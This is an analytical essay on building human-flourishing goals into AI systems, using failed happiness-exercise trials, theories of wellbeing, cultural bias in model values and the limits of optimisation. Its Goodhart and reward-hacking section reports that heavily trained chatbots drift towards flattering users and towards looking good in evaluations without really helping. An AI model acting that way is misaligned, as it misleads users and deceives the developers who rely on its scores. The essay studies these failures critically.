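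The proposal's measures carry a similar risk. Because tracking long-term flourishing is slow, Laukkonen and colleagues want short-term signs that predict it. Their suggestions include immediate changes in how independent, capable and connected to others a user feels, and whether the user learns to do a task without help. The last is promising because an observer can check it. The paper takes the three feelings from a psychological theory, but it reports no test of whether changes in them after a chatbot conversation predict how the person is doing a year later. Someone should run that test first, because gratitude exercises show that an intervention can lift mood much more than life satisfaction.

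### Whose values the models express

When principles are general, the model's existing habits shape how it applies them, so the source of those habits matters. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues compared an OpenAI model's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (r = −0.70). The model's answers were closest to those of people in WEIRD societies.

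Durmus and colleagues (2023) found much the same with another set of survey questions. By default, the model they tested answered most like people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from a particular country, it gave answers closer to that country's, but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

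Fine-tuning a model to be a good assistant can narrow its range further. Laukkonen and colleagues describe work by Sorensen and colleagues in which models gave less varied answers after this training and matched the spread of human opinion less well. We would expect this from the reward formula when the penalty is weak, because a small majority among raters becomes a near-certainty in the model.

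These models are several generations old, and survey answers may be a poor guide to a model's values in any case. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models gave different answers when only the format of the questions changed. A model that matched a culture on some issues often didn't match it on others, and instructions to represent a particular culture had erratic effects.

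A study that finds a model "American" on one questionnaire may get a different result after a small change in wording. This weakens the claim that models have a stable Western outlook, but it is also a problem for users. A woman in Lagos who asks about her duty to her brother could get different advice depending on how she phrases the question. Answering a survey is also a different task from giving advice, so a designer would learn more by comparing the advice that people in different countries receive.

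Some governments choose the values themselves. Chinese law requires AI systems that generate text to follow "core socialist values", and researchers have built benchmarks to test for them.

Developers have also asked the public what principles their models should follow. Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to have about a thousand people draft principles, then trained a model on the result. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, that model showed less social bias than before and did equally well on other tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec where they disagreed with it, though it turned down some of their requests. Public input makes the principles more legitimate, but it isn't evidence of their effects, because a thousand people can agree that gratitude makes everyone happier even if it doesn't.

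### How far written principles change behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models can fall short of the documents meant to guide them. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but Claude's replies may not always live up to it. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

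In 2025, *SpecEval* tested whether AI models follow their developers' published rules. It took more than 100 statements from those rules, generated prompts to test each one, and used the developers' own models to judge the replies. Across 16 models from six developers, it found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. A developer's own model may be a lenient judge, so the true gaps could be larger.

Experiments at Anthropic suggest that the way a developer teaches a principle strongly affects how the model behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training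 on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

That last result should worry anyone who wants to raise a system's score on a flourishing benchmark by training it on similar questions, because the score could rise while the system's advice outside the test stayed the same.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic in a December 2026 update on his team's priorities. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some kinds of training could carry over well while most don't. A developer who has trained a chatbot to respect people's choices about their careers therefore can't assume that it will do the same when someone asks about leaving a marriage. All of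 this evidence concerns whether models follow their principles, not whether users' lives improve.

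## What a failed intervention shows about a supposed universal good

It is tempting to draw a simple warning for AI developers from the history of happiness exercises. Written out as an argument, the warning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Psychologists and promoters presented certain exercises as good for people everywhere.
2. Larger and more varied trials found that the benefits were often small, differed between countries or did not appear at all.
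3. If an exercise doesn't benefit people everywhere, the good behind it is probably not a universal good.
4. AI developers write goods into their systems on the same kind of support.
5. So developers should doubt that the goods they write in are good for everyone.

The first premise describes the promoters better than the researchers, some of whom warned that no single activity would help everybody. The second holds for gratitude exercises and school mindfulness lessons but not for every intervention, since rethinking a bad situation improved mood almost everywhere. The argument therefore depends on whether a failed exercise casts doubt on the good it was meant to promote, and whether the goods developers write into AI have the same kind of support as the exercises did.

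### Four claims about gratitude

Someone who says that gratitude is good for people may be making any of four claims:

- **Good in itself:** a person's life goes better for having gratitude in it, whatever else gratitude leads to.
- **Cause of wellbeing:** being grateful makes people's lives go better in other ways, for example by making them happier.
- **Product of an exercise:** a particular task, such as listing five blessings, makes people more grateful.
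- **Source of a higher score:** people who do the task give higher answers on a wellbeing questionnaire.

Being good for a person is not the same as being morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the example of giving to charity, which may be morally admirable whether or not it makes the giver's life go better. Similarly, a man may owe his sister thanks for years of help even if feeling thankful doesn't improve his wellbeing.

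Trials directly test only whether a task raises a score. Some also ask people how grateful or mindful they feel, to test whether the task produced the intended good. Showing that gratitude itself causes wellbeing is harder. The surveys and diaries in *Gratitude and Wellbeing* link the two in many countries, but a correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other. No trial can show whether gratitude is good in itself.

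The evidence on mindfulness and gratitude fell short in different ways. The MYRIAD lessons barely taught pupils to be mindful, so they provide little evidence of how mindfulness would have affected those pupils. Gratitude exercises do lift mood, but Coles and colleagues could not expect them to improve life satisfaction in a randomly selected country.

A simple calculation shows how much a failure should change a designer's mind. Suppose she is 60% sure that an exercise makes people grateful, 80% sure that gratitude makes people happier and 90% sure that the questionnaire would detect the gain. If these are independent, and a large trial succeeds only when all three are true, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43. If the trial fails, her confidence that gratitude makes people happier should fall to:

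(0.80 − 0.43) ÷ (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.65

The table gives the results for the other claims and for trials that also measured gratitude. It assumes she started out 70% sure that gratitude is good in itself.

| Claim | Before the trial | Trial fails | Trial fails, though people became more grateful | Trial fails, and people did not become more grateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exercise makes people grateful | 60% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
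| Gratitude makes people happier | 80% | 65% | 29% | 80% |
| The questionnaire detects the gain | 90% | 82% | 64% | 90% |
| Gratitude is good in itself | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A failure on its own counts most against the exercise, because she was least sure of that claim. The MYRIAD result resembles the last column. The Norwegian result may too, if Boggio was right to suggest to Jones that the standard exercises don't make Norwegians grateful.

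If a gratitude exercise fails to make people happier in a trial, someone who thinks gratitude is good in itself need not change her view, because she never used it to predict the result. But if she thinks gratitude is good only because it makes people happy, she is making a causal claim, and the failed trial should make her less confident in it.

So the third premise is wrong as stated. A failed exercise is evidence that the exercise doesn't work, and sometimes that the good it was meant to promote doesn't make people happier. Whether it is also evidence that the supposed good isn't good for people depends on what makes a life go well.

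### What a failed trial means under each theory of wellbeing

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the theory its simplest form, valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Hedonists think only pleasure is good in itself, so gratitude can be good only through its effect on pleasure and pain. So for a hedonist, a trial that tracked people's feelings for long enough would come close to testing whether gratitude is good for them.

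For a hedonist, the value of a better mood depends on how long it lasts. If a gratitude exercise lifts mood by 0.37 standard deviations for ten minutes and the effect then disappears, the average gain over a 16-hour waking day is 0.37 × 10 ÷ 960, or about 0.004 standard deviations. A hedonist should therefore take the disappointing trials seriously.

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. You could plug into it for life and have any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, without knowing they weren't real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and not just feel as if they are doing them. If he was right, a mood questionnaire doesn't measure everything that makes a life good. Hedonists can reply that this intuition may be mistaken, and that people may get more pleasure when they care about things other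 than pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one example.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. Life-satisfaction questionnaires fit this theory better than they fit hedonism, since people answer them by comparing their lives with their own ideals. On this view, a mindfulness course that doesn't calm a student has failed her if she took it to feel calmer. But an exercise that makes a woman notice kindness gives her what she wants if she wants to be someone who notices it, even if her mood stays the same.

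Simple versions of desire theory, in which every satisfied desire makes a life better, give strange results. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose. By this theory, becoming addicted would be good for you, because you could satisfy that desire every day. A chatbot that gave its user an urge to check in each morning, and then satisfied it, would seem to be good for the user in the same way.

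Desire theorists can give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if fully informed. But philosophers still disagree about John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some accept that this would be the best life for her, while others think she is missing something.

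Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If gratitude is one of these things, an exercise that makes people grateful has done them good even if their mood scores don't change. Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, later proposed his own list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, of which a mood questionnaire measures only the first.

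Critics call such lists elitist because they can imply that something is good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a hybrid theory, in which the listed items benefit people only if they enjoy or want them. The table compares what the theories imply about an exercise that makes people more grateful but no happier.

| Theory | Did the exercise do people good? |
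|---|---|
| Hedonism | No |
| Desire satisfaction | Yes, for those who wanted to be more grateful |
| Objective list | Yes, if gratitude is on the list |
| Hybrid | Yes, if gratitude is on the list and they wanted it |

Laukkonen and colleagues expect these theories to support each other in practice, but here they lead to different conclusions. A developer who hasn't chosen between them can't say whether this exercise worked. Even choosing one wouldn't settle how a chatbot should treat people, because someone can believe that poetry is good for everybody and still think it wrong to push it on anyone.

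### One good with many local forms

In *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum draws on Aristotle to explain how a good can be universal even though people practise it differently. She starts with parts of life that nobody can avoid, such as facing death, managing bodily appetites and sharing scarce things. She first defines the virtue for each part only as choosing and responding well in it. People can then argue about what that involves.

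Aristotle's example of thunder shows why this is a single argument. People first used the word for a noise in the clouds, whatever that turned out to be. Those who thought Zeus made the noise and those who explain it scientifically disagree about the same thing, and one account is better than the other.

Gratitude fits this pattern. Everybody starts life helpless and depends on other people, so everybody has to respond somehow to being helped. "Responding well to people who help you" is a general description of the good. Writing down five blessings is one specific way to do it, and the Japanese and Korean custom of saying "I'm sorry" for a favour is another. The 34-country study tested six specific ways. Weak results in Norway are a reason not to recommend those six there, but they hardly show that Norwegians don't need to respond well to kindness.

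Nussbaum accepts that a question about a general good may have several right answers, and that one answer can take many local forms. Friends in modern England and ancient Athens had different customs for visiting each other, but in both places they could wish each other well and enjoy each other's company. She still thinks some answers are wrong. Aristotle criticised a law in the city of Cyme under which a man was guilty of murder if the accuser brought enough of his own relatives as witnesses.

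One objection is that culture shapes even the basic experiences, so that fear of death and desire aren't the same experiences in every society. Nussbaum concedes that nobody can describe these experiences from a neutral position. But she points out that people from different countries discuss hunger or fairness as shared problems, and their bodies use food in much the same way. That seems enough to start a discussion, though not to guarantee agreement.

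A label can also favour one answer before the discussion begins. Aristotle called the virtue concerned with anger "mildness of temper", which suggests that people shouldn't get very angry. "Personal growth" could do the same in a constitution, because some people think a good life means faithfully keeping to the role their parents had.

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy, moving about freely and taking part in politics. One concerns the emotions and includes being able to love, grieve and experience gratitude. So this well-known list of universal goods includes the ability to feel gratitude, but not the practice of it.

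This distinction leaves people free to choose. Nussbaum's example is the Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics but support other citizens' right to vote. A chatbot that followed her approach might help a user find the words to thank an old teacher, but it wouldn't keep assigning gratitude lists to someone who had shown no interest in them.

Nussbaum also argues that satisfaction is an unreliable goal because people who have been denied something for long enough may stop wanting it. *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism* (Gavran Miloš, 2026) discusses one of her examples, in which women grow up expecting to do all the housework, get no education and eat only after everyone else has finished. They may not want anything different, so a survey could record them as satisfied. The capability approach instead measures whether they could go to school or eat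 properly if they wanted to.

Amartya Sen, the economist who pioneered the approach, has refused to endorse a definitive list, apparently because he wants people to settle the question democratically. Nussbaum replies that promoting freedom in general gives too little guidance, since some freedoms limit others. For example, a factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. A developer who told a model only to "support people's freedom" would face the same problem.

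### Does "wellbeing" mean the same thing in every conversation?

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, doubts that a single general theory can tell us whether someone is doing well. Gavran Miloš retells her example of Masha, a pregnant woman who falls in the street. A stranger asks whether she is all right and is satisfied once it's clear that she can walk. Over dinner, Masha tells a close friend that she is anxious about her partner's insecure job and unhappy about leaving her PhD, and the friend concludes that she isn't doing well. A social worker then asks about money and support, and decides that she is fine.

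Alexandrova concludes that the standard for "doing well" changes with the situation. More controversially, she also concludes that what wellbeing consists of changes, and that it can be physical safety, emotional life or material security.

In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, Alexandrova argues that this makes general theories nearly useless for checking a questionnaire. Nobody can start from hedonism and work out whether a quality-of-life survey for diabetes patients measures what it should. She wants philosophers to develop theories for particular groups and purposes instead. A review of her 2017 book, *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives toddlers as an example of such a group.

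If she is right, a trial result applies only to the kind of wellbeing that mattered in that trial. An exercise that cheers students up for ten minutes may not improve a widower's wellbeing as his doctor or daughter understands it. A chatbot may talk to someone with a twisted ankle, someone considering divorce and someone applying for housing benefit. An average wellbeing score for all three would be hard to interpret.

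In *Against Contextualism about Prudential Discourse*, Guy Fletcher rejects Alexandrova's account. According to Gavran Miloš, Fletcher accepts that standards vary but thinks the stranger and the friend are looking at different aspects of the same wellbeing. Otherwise they would be talking about different things and couldn't disagree about how Masha is doing. Jennifer Hawkins, another critic, adds that when Masha tells a stranger "I'm fine", she may mean only that she doesn't need help. Gavran Miloš agrees with both and fears that without a shared concept of wellbeing nobody could criticise a bad local standard.

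Fletcher and Hawkins seem to have the stronger argument. The friend can understand why the stranger was reassured and still think that Masha's life is going badly. But Alexandrova's practical point holds, because different aspects of wellbeing matter in different conversations even if they all belong to one thing. A designer still has to decide which aspect a score measures and when that aspect is relevant.

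### Moral principles don't come from trials

Defenders of AI constitutions can reply that the comparison with happiness exercises is mistaken. Nobody needs a trial to know that it is wrong to manipulate a grieving widow into buying something, and it would still be wrong if a trial found that manipulated widows felt happier. Anthropic says it wants Claude to have good values in the way a person can have them, and people don't usually get their values from experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even philosophers who defend a theory of wellbeing have to rely on reflective judgement.

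This is a good reply for honesty and respect, and it shows that the fourth premise is too broad. But many principles combine a moral judgement with a factual one. For example, "Care about lonely users by encouraging them to meditate" combines a moral principle, caring about lonely users, with the assumption that meditating will help them. Authors can separate the two by asking whether any trial result would make them rewrite the sentence. If one would, they should find out what the trials show.

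Moral judgement can also go wrong. Aristotle noted that the early Greeks carried swords everywhere and bought their wives from one another, which presumably seemed proper to many of them. The errors that inflated the happiness research, such as small samples and unpublished failures, have no close equivalent in moral judgement, but drawing on a narrow range of people does. Psychologists tested their exercises mostly on people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and a small group of employees at one company might likewise mistake what is normal around them for what is good for everyone. Criticism from people with other ways of life might correct that mistake, but more trials wouldn't.

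### Disagreement doesn't refute a universal good

People once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, and their disagreement didn't make it acceptable. Different results in different countries are even weaker evidence against a universal good, because they can occur without any disagreement. Nussbaum mentions that a pregnant woman needs more nutrients than a woman who isn't pregnant to be equally healthy. The same diet would affect them differently, yet health is good for both. Similarly, Norwegians and Mexicans could value gratitude equally but respond differently to writing the same kind of gratitude list.

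All of this is correct, so varying effects don't show that nothing is good for everyone. But a developer has to decide what to write into an AI system as well as what is true. When people in some countries set a lower ideal for happiness than people in others, at least one group may be mistaken, but a developer has no agreed way to tell which. Writing one group's ideal into a system that both groups use would still mean choosing for the other.

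Nussbaum thinks she can justify her list of central capabilities to people all over the world, but she doesn't think this gives anyone the right to impose it. She would use the list to persuade, and would accept military or economic sanctions only against certain very serious crimes. A developer can follow the same rule by having a model explain why friendship matters to most people, but not press a user who prefers solitude.

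### Small benefits can add up

A small average benefit can matter when many people receive it. Suppose everyone in a population of a million gained 0.19 standard deviations in wellbeing, the average effect Choi and colleagues found for gratitude exercises. If wellbeing scores follow a bell curve and 10% of people started below some worrying level, about 7% would be below it afterwards, or roughly 30,000 fewer people. Choi and colleagues also found larger effects when researchers combined several types of gratitude exercise, so a designer might achieve more than the average effect.

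This is a strong case for offering the exercise, but a weaker one for prescribing it to everyone. If a million people each spent three minutes on a gratitude exercise, it would take 50,000 hours in total. Researchers don't yet know how long the benefit lasts. The exercise would be an excellent use of people's time if the benefit lasted a month, but probably a poor one if it lasted ten minutes. The estimate that 30,000 people would move out of the worrying range also assumes that everyone gains equally. If the people who were already doing well gained most, the number would be far lower.

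In a country where the exercise slightly lowered life satisfaction, a chatbot that recommended it to every user would slightly harm a very large number of people. The risk is lower if the exercise is optional, because people who dislike it can stop.

### Which specifications are most at risk

The warning applies with very different force to different kinds of instruction.

| Kind of specification | Example | What has to be true | Force of the warning |
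|---|---|---|---|
| Particular practice | "Suggest a gratitude list to users who feel low" | The list helps this user, and helps more than another reply would | Strong |
| Numerical target | "Raise users' life-satisfaction scores" | Scores mean the same thing everywhere, higher is always better, and the score leaves out nothing important | Strong |
| General good | "Support people's relationships" | Relationships are good for people in some form | Weak |
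| Protection against harm | "Don't manipulate users" | Manipulation wrongs or harms people | Weakest |

An instruction to recommend a practice is justified only if the practice produces the good, the good improves the user's life, and the gain is worth the time. Most of the failures in the trials involved these conditions, so a developer should want evidence from people like the system's users before writing such an instruction.

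Numerical targets can mislead even where an exercise works, because developers have to choose which feelings or judgements to count, and the choice can change the result. Alexandrova recalls that measuring people's moment-to-moment experience of colonoscopies and measuring their later judgements produced different results for how painful the procedures were overall. A satisfaction score can also be high because people have stopped hoping for more. In *On the Science of Wellbeing*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Alexandrova criticises a "simplistic 'social planner' ideology" in the field. Nussbaum would at least limit any such target, since she thinks nobody should lose freedom of speech or religion to raise overall wellbeing.

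General goods are safer to write into AI because people can pursue them in many ways. If one way of supporting friendship fails in Norway, the model can try another without anyone rewriting the principle. Evidence can still count against a general good. If careful studies found that close relationships did little for people's lives, developers who valued them only as a route to happiness would have reason to reconsider, though those who thought friendship good in itself would not.

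Failed interventions cast the least doubt on protections against harm, partly because people agree on these protections more easily. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to do more than avoid harm, but they accept that it is easier to say what a model shouldn't do than to define flourishing across different settings. Nussbaum thinks people everywhere recoil from bodily pain before any culture teaches them to.

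Even so, people disagree about what counts as harm. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but that a model may be free to help run a factory farm more efficiently, which some people consider seriously wrong. A protection can also include an untested practice. A rule against encouraging self-harm needs no trial, but a rule telling a chatbot to answer every mention of self-harm with a breathing exercise does, because the exercise might not help and some users might take it as a sign that the chatbot wasn't listening.

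## How a mistaken good spreads through an AI system, and what designers can do

Psychologists who recommend a useless exercise waste their clients' and readers' time, but a developer who builds that recommendation into a chatbot can waste the time of millions. Common methods of selecting and training for good results can make the mistake worse. In trials so far, people have readily followed AI advice about their lives but gained little from it.

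### One rule for millions of people

A Pew survey found that around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) estimates that up to 10% of the world's population regularly uses language models, and that up to 20% of those users, or as many as 160 million people, regularly ask for personal advice.

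Suppose 1,000 psychologists each have a 30% chance of recommending an exercise that doesn't work. If they judge independently, about 300 of them will get it wrong. Their clients can compare results, and researchers can see that some clients do better than others. If a developer with the same 30% chance of error writes one rule for everybody, there is a 30% chance that every user gets the bad advice, and otherwise none do. The average number of people misled is the same, but if the developer is wrong, no users have received different advice, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

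Real psychologists are less independent than this, since many relied on the same inflated studies. A developer also has one advantage over them, because once it knows a rule is bad, it can remove the rule from every new conversation within days, while old self-help books stay in circulation.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Developers often test several options and keep the one that scores highest. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that they should expect the chosen option to fall short of its score, even if none of the estimates is biased. The highest score probably reflects luck as well as quality. In the paper's simplest example, reproduced in a forum entry called *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, entirely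 because of random error.

Now suppose that a developer compares ten happiness exercises, each of which really raises wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations. Each exercise has its own trial with 30 people per group, so the standard error is about 0.26. The highest of ten such estimates is, on average, 1.54 standard errors too high:

0.2 + 1.54 × 0.26 ≈ 0.60

The winning exercise appears three times as effective as it is. Publication bias can't be the cause, because the developer has seen all ten results.

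Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. The noisier the estimate, the larger the adjustment:

adjusted effect = expected effect + (estimate − expected effect) × spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²)

The spread, meaning how much the true effects differ from one exercise to another, was at most 0.08 in the 34-country gratitude study. With that spread and an expected effect of 0.2, the estimate of 0.60 falls to less than 0.24. But the method depends on a sensible starting expectation, and someone who trusted the 2009 meta-analysis would have started at 0.61.

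In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. The true values of gratitude exercises are close together, so a developer who picks the top scorer is probably choosing mostly by luck.

### What happens when training pushes on a proxy

Choosing among ten finished exercises is a mild form of optimisation. Training goes further, because it keeps changing a chatbot's replies to make them score higher, and some replies score highly for bad reasons. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

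measure = goal + discrepancy

The goal could be how much a reply helps the user, and the measure could be the user's rating. If the gap between the two is unrelated to the goal, and both the gap and the goal follow bell curves, replies with higher ratings still tend to be better, but by less than the ratings indicate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) equates this mild form of Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse.

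The problem is worse if extreme discrepancies are more common than in a bell curve. The highest ratings may then go mostly to replies that people greatly overrate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak Goodhart" for cases where pushing the measure higher stops helping, and "strong Goodhart" for cases where it does harm. They suggest that, for some distributions with many extreme values, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can backfire even if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal.

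*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible replies. The table applies it to a user who has had a bad day. The score is weighted 60% on real benefit and 40% on superficial appeal.

| Reply | Frequency before training | Real benefit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what happened and helps | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Suggests a gratitude list | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
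| Flatters the user | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the score looks like a good guide because it ranks the helpful reply above the gratitude list, and flattery is too rare to matter. The next table shows the effect of training, using the same theoretical formula as the earlier example of a bad day. A smaller penalty means harder training.

| Penalty (β) | Replies that flatter | Average score | Average real benefit |
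|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Close to zero | Nearly 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Light training helps users, but heavy training leaves them worse off than no training. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score could not tell when to stop.

Researchers have found the same pattern in language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained models against an imperfect reward model and graded them with a better one. With enough training, the grades from the better model fell. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a model that fails in this way usually learns to look good in evaluations without doing what its developers wanted, rather than collapsing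 altogether.

### Do people benefit from a chatbot's advice?

The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Luettgau and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK and had each of them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and interests.

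Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% had. In the control group, where the chatbot often gave advice about hobbies, about 60% had followed it.

The personal advice did not improve people's wellbeing any more than the chat about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower on a combined wellbeing scale, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed their advice reported greater improvements than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Someone who is ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

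The trial compared two kinds of chatbot conversation, so it can't show whether either was better than no conversation. It also tested a single session with a model that is now old, and a filter blocked any harmful replies. But it shows that a developer can't judge advice by how many users follow it, because the personal advice would look like a clear success by that measure.

Longer use has not produced clear benefits either. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points higher than the colder ones for engagement, on a 100-point scale,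 but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. After a month, the friendlier versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

This is a real example of a misleading proxy. Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, where the friendlier chatbot appeals most. Some users also came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that the friendlier versions caused this in about one extra person for every 23 who used them.

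The most encouraging trial tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks how users feel and suggests the kinds of exercises positive psychologists developed, such as writing down three good things, complimenting someone or going for a mindful walk. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave 486 students at three American colleges either the app or a place on a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app had more positive affect than the others (d = 0.33). They also became less lonely and felt a greater sense of belonging.

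Flourish had no significant effect on negative affect, depression, anxiety or stress, and many of its benefits were only just statistically significant. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the benefits may have come from having a new app and expecting it to help. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it. Still, the app encourages users to contact other people, which may explain its social benefits. A trial against another engaging app could test this.

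### Can a model predict who is satisfied?

A developer might hope to avoid such trials by asking a language model how different people would respond. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), later published in *PNAS*. They gave four models profiles of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, including each person's age, income, health, job and country. The models then estimated each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

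The four models' estimates were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. Ordinary statistical formulas were off by 1.37 points, but they had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to answers from the same survey. All four models made their largest errors for the least satisfied people, whom designers of a wellbeing feature would presumably most want to help.

The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances, countries' actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' estimates mostly fell within half a point of the American level. They failed to predict the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and they overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Their errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access.

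Some of the errors resemble popular ideas about happiness. Three of the four models gave education too much weight, and all four gave too little to how free people felt. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that models may absorb claims from widely cited but weak research. They did not test this, but if they are right, an exaggerated finding about gratitude could influence a chatbot whose developer had never mentioned gratitude.

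Another experiment shows how such a claim might spread. Researchers gave four models fake scientific papers reporting that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. Three of the models then changed their estimates of life satisfaction for people with similar-sounding traits that the papers did not mention, such as hearing messages from mythical beings. A model given papers reporting that gratitude lists raise wellbeing might likewise predict that other kinds of positive thinking do.

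Newer models have some of the same problems. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six of them on 93,901 people. Within income groups, real life-satisfaction scores had an average standard deviation of 2.17. The models' estimates varied less than the real scores, from 24% less for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 60% less for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of this reduction is unavoidable, because a best guess about someone can't reflect what their profile leaves out. The models did correctly show that satisfaction varies more among poorer people.

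A developer who tests a guideline on simulated users could find almost nobody who is deeply unhappy, because the simulated satisfaction scores cluster too closely around the average. Suppose that average satisfaction is 7 and scores follow a bell curve. About 8% of people would score below 4 with the real spread, but fewer than 0.1% would with the spread of GPT-5.6 Luna's estimates.

### Four ways to rewrite the gratitude guideline

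The guideline "encourage users to practise gratitude" is an instruction to recommend a particular practice. Instructions of this kind are the most vulnerable to failed trials. The table shows what it might become under four approaches.

| Approach | Possible new guideline |
|---|---|
| Test it in each population | "Suggest gratitude exercises where a trial has found that they help" |
| Judge it by the prediction interval | "Offer gratitude exercises as a way to lift mood, and don't promise a more satisfying life" |
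| State the general good | "Help users respond to kindness in ways they choose" |
| Ask the people affected | Wording that members of the public have proposed and agreed on |

### Testing it in each population

To test the guideline, a developer could randomly assign users to the same chatbot with or without it. That comparison is fairer than a waiting list, because people who don't get the gratitude suggestion still get a reply. *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being* (Zhang, Leung and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot adapted for parents of autistic children in Hong Kong. The study had no control group, so it could show whether parents found the chatbot acceptable but not how much it helped them.

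A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people per group. Gratitude's average effect on life satisfaction was 0.12, so a trial to detect it would need about 1,090 people per group, or 2,180 per country. Covering 34 countries would take about 74,000 people. A large developer has enough users for this, but it would need their consent, and many would have to answer questions again months later, when the developer might already have replaced the model.

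Even with trials of this size, about seven of the 34 would fail to detect the benefit if the guideline worked equally well in every country. The developer can reduce such errors by adjusting each country's result towards the overall average, using the same formula as for the ten exercises.

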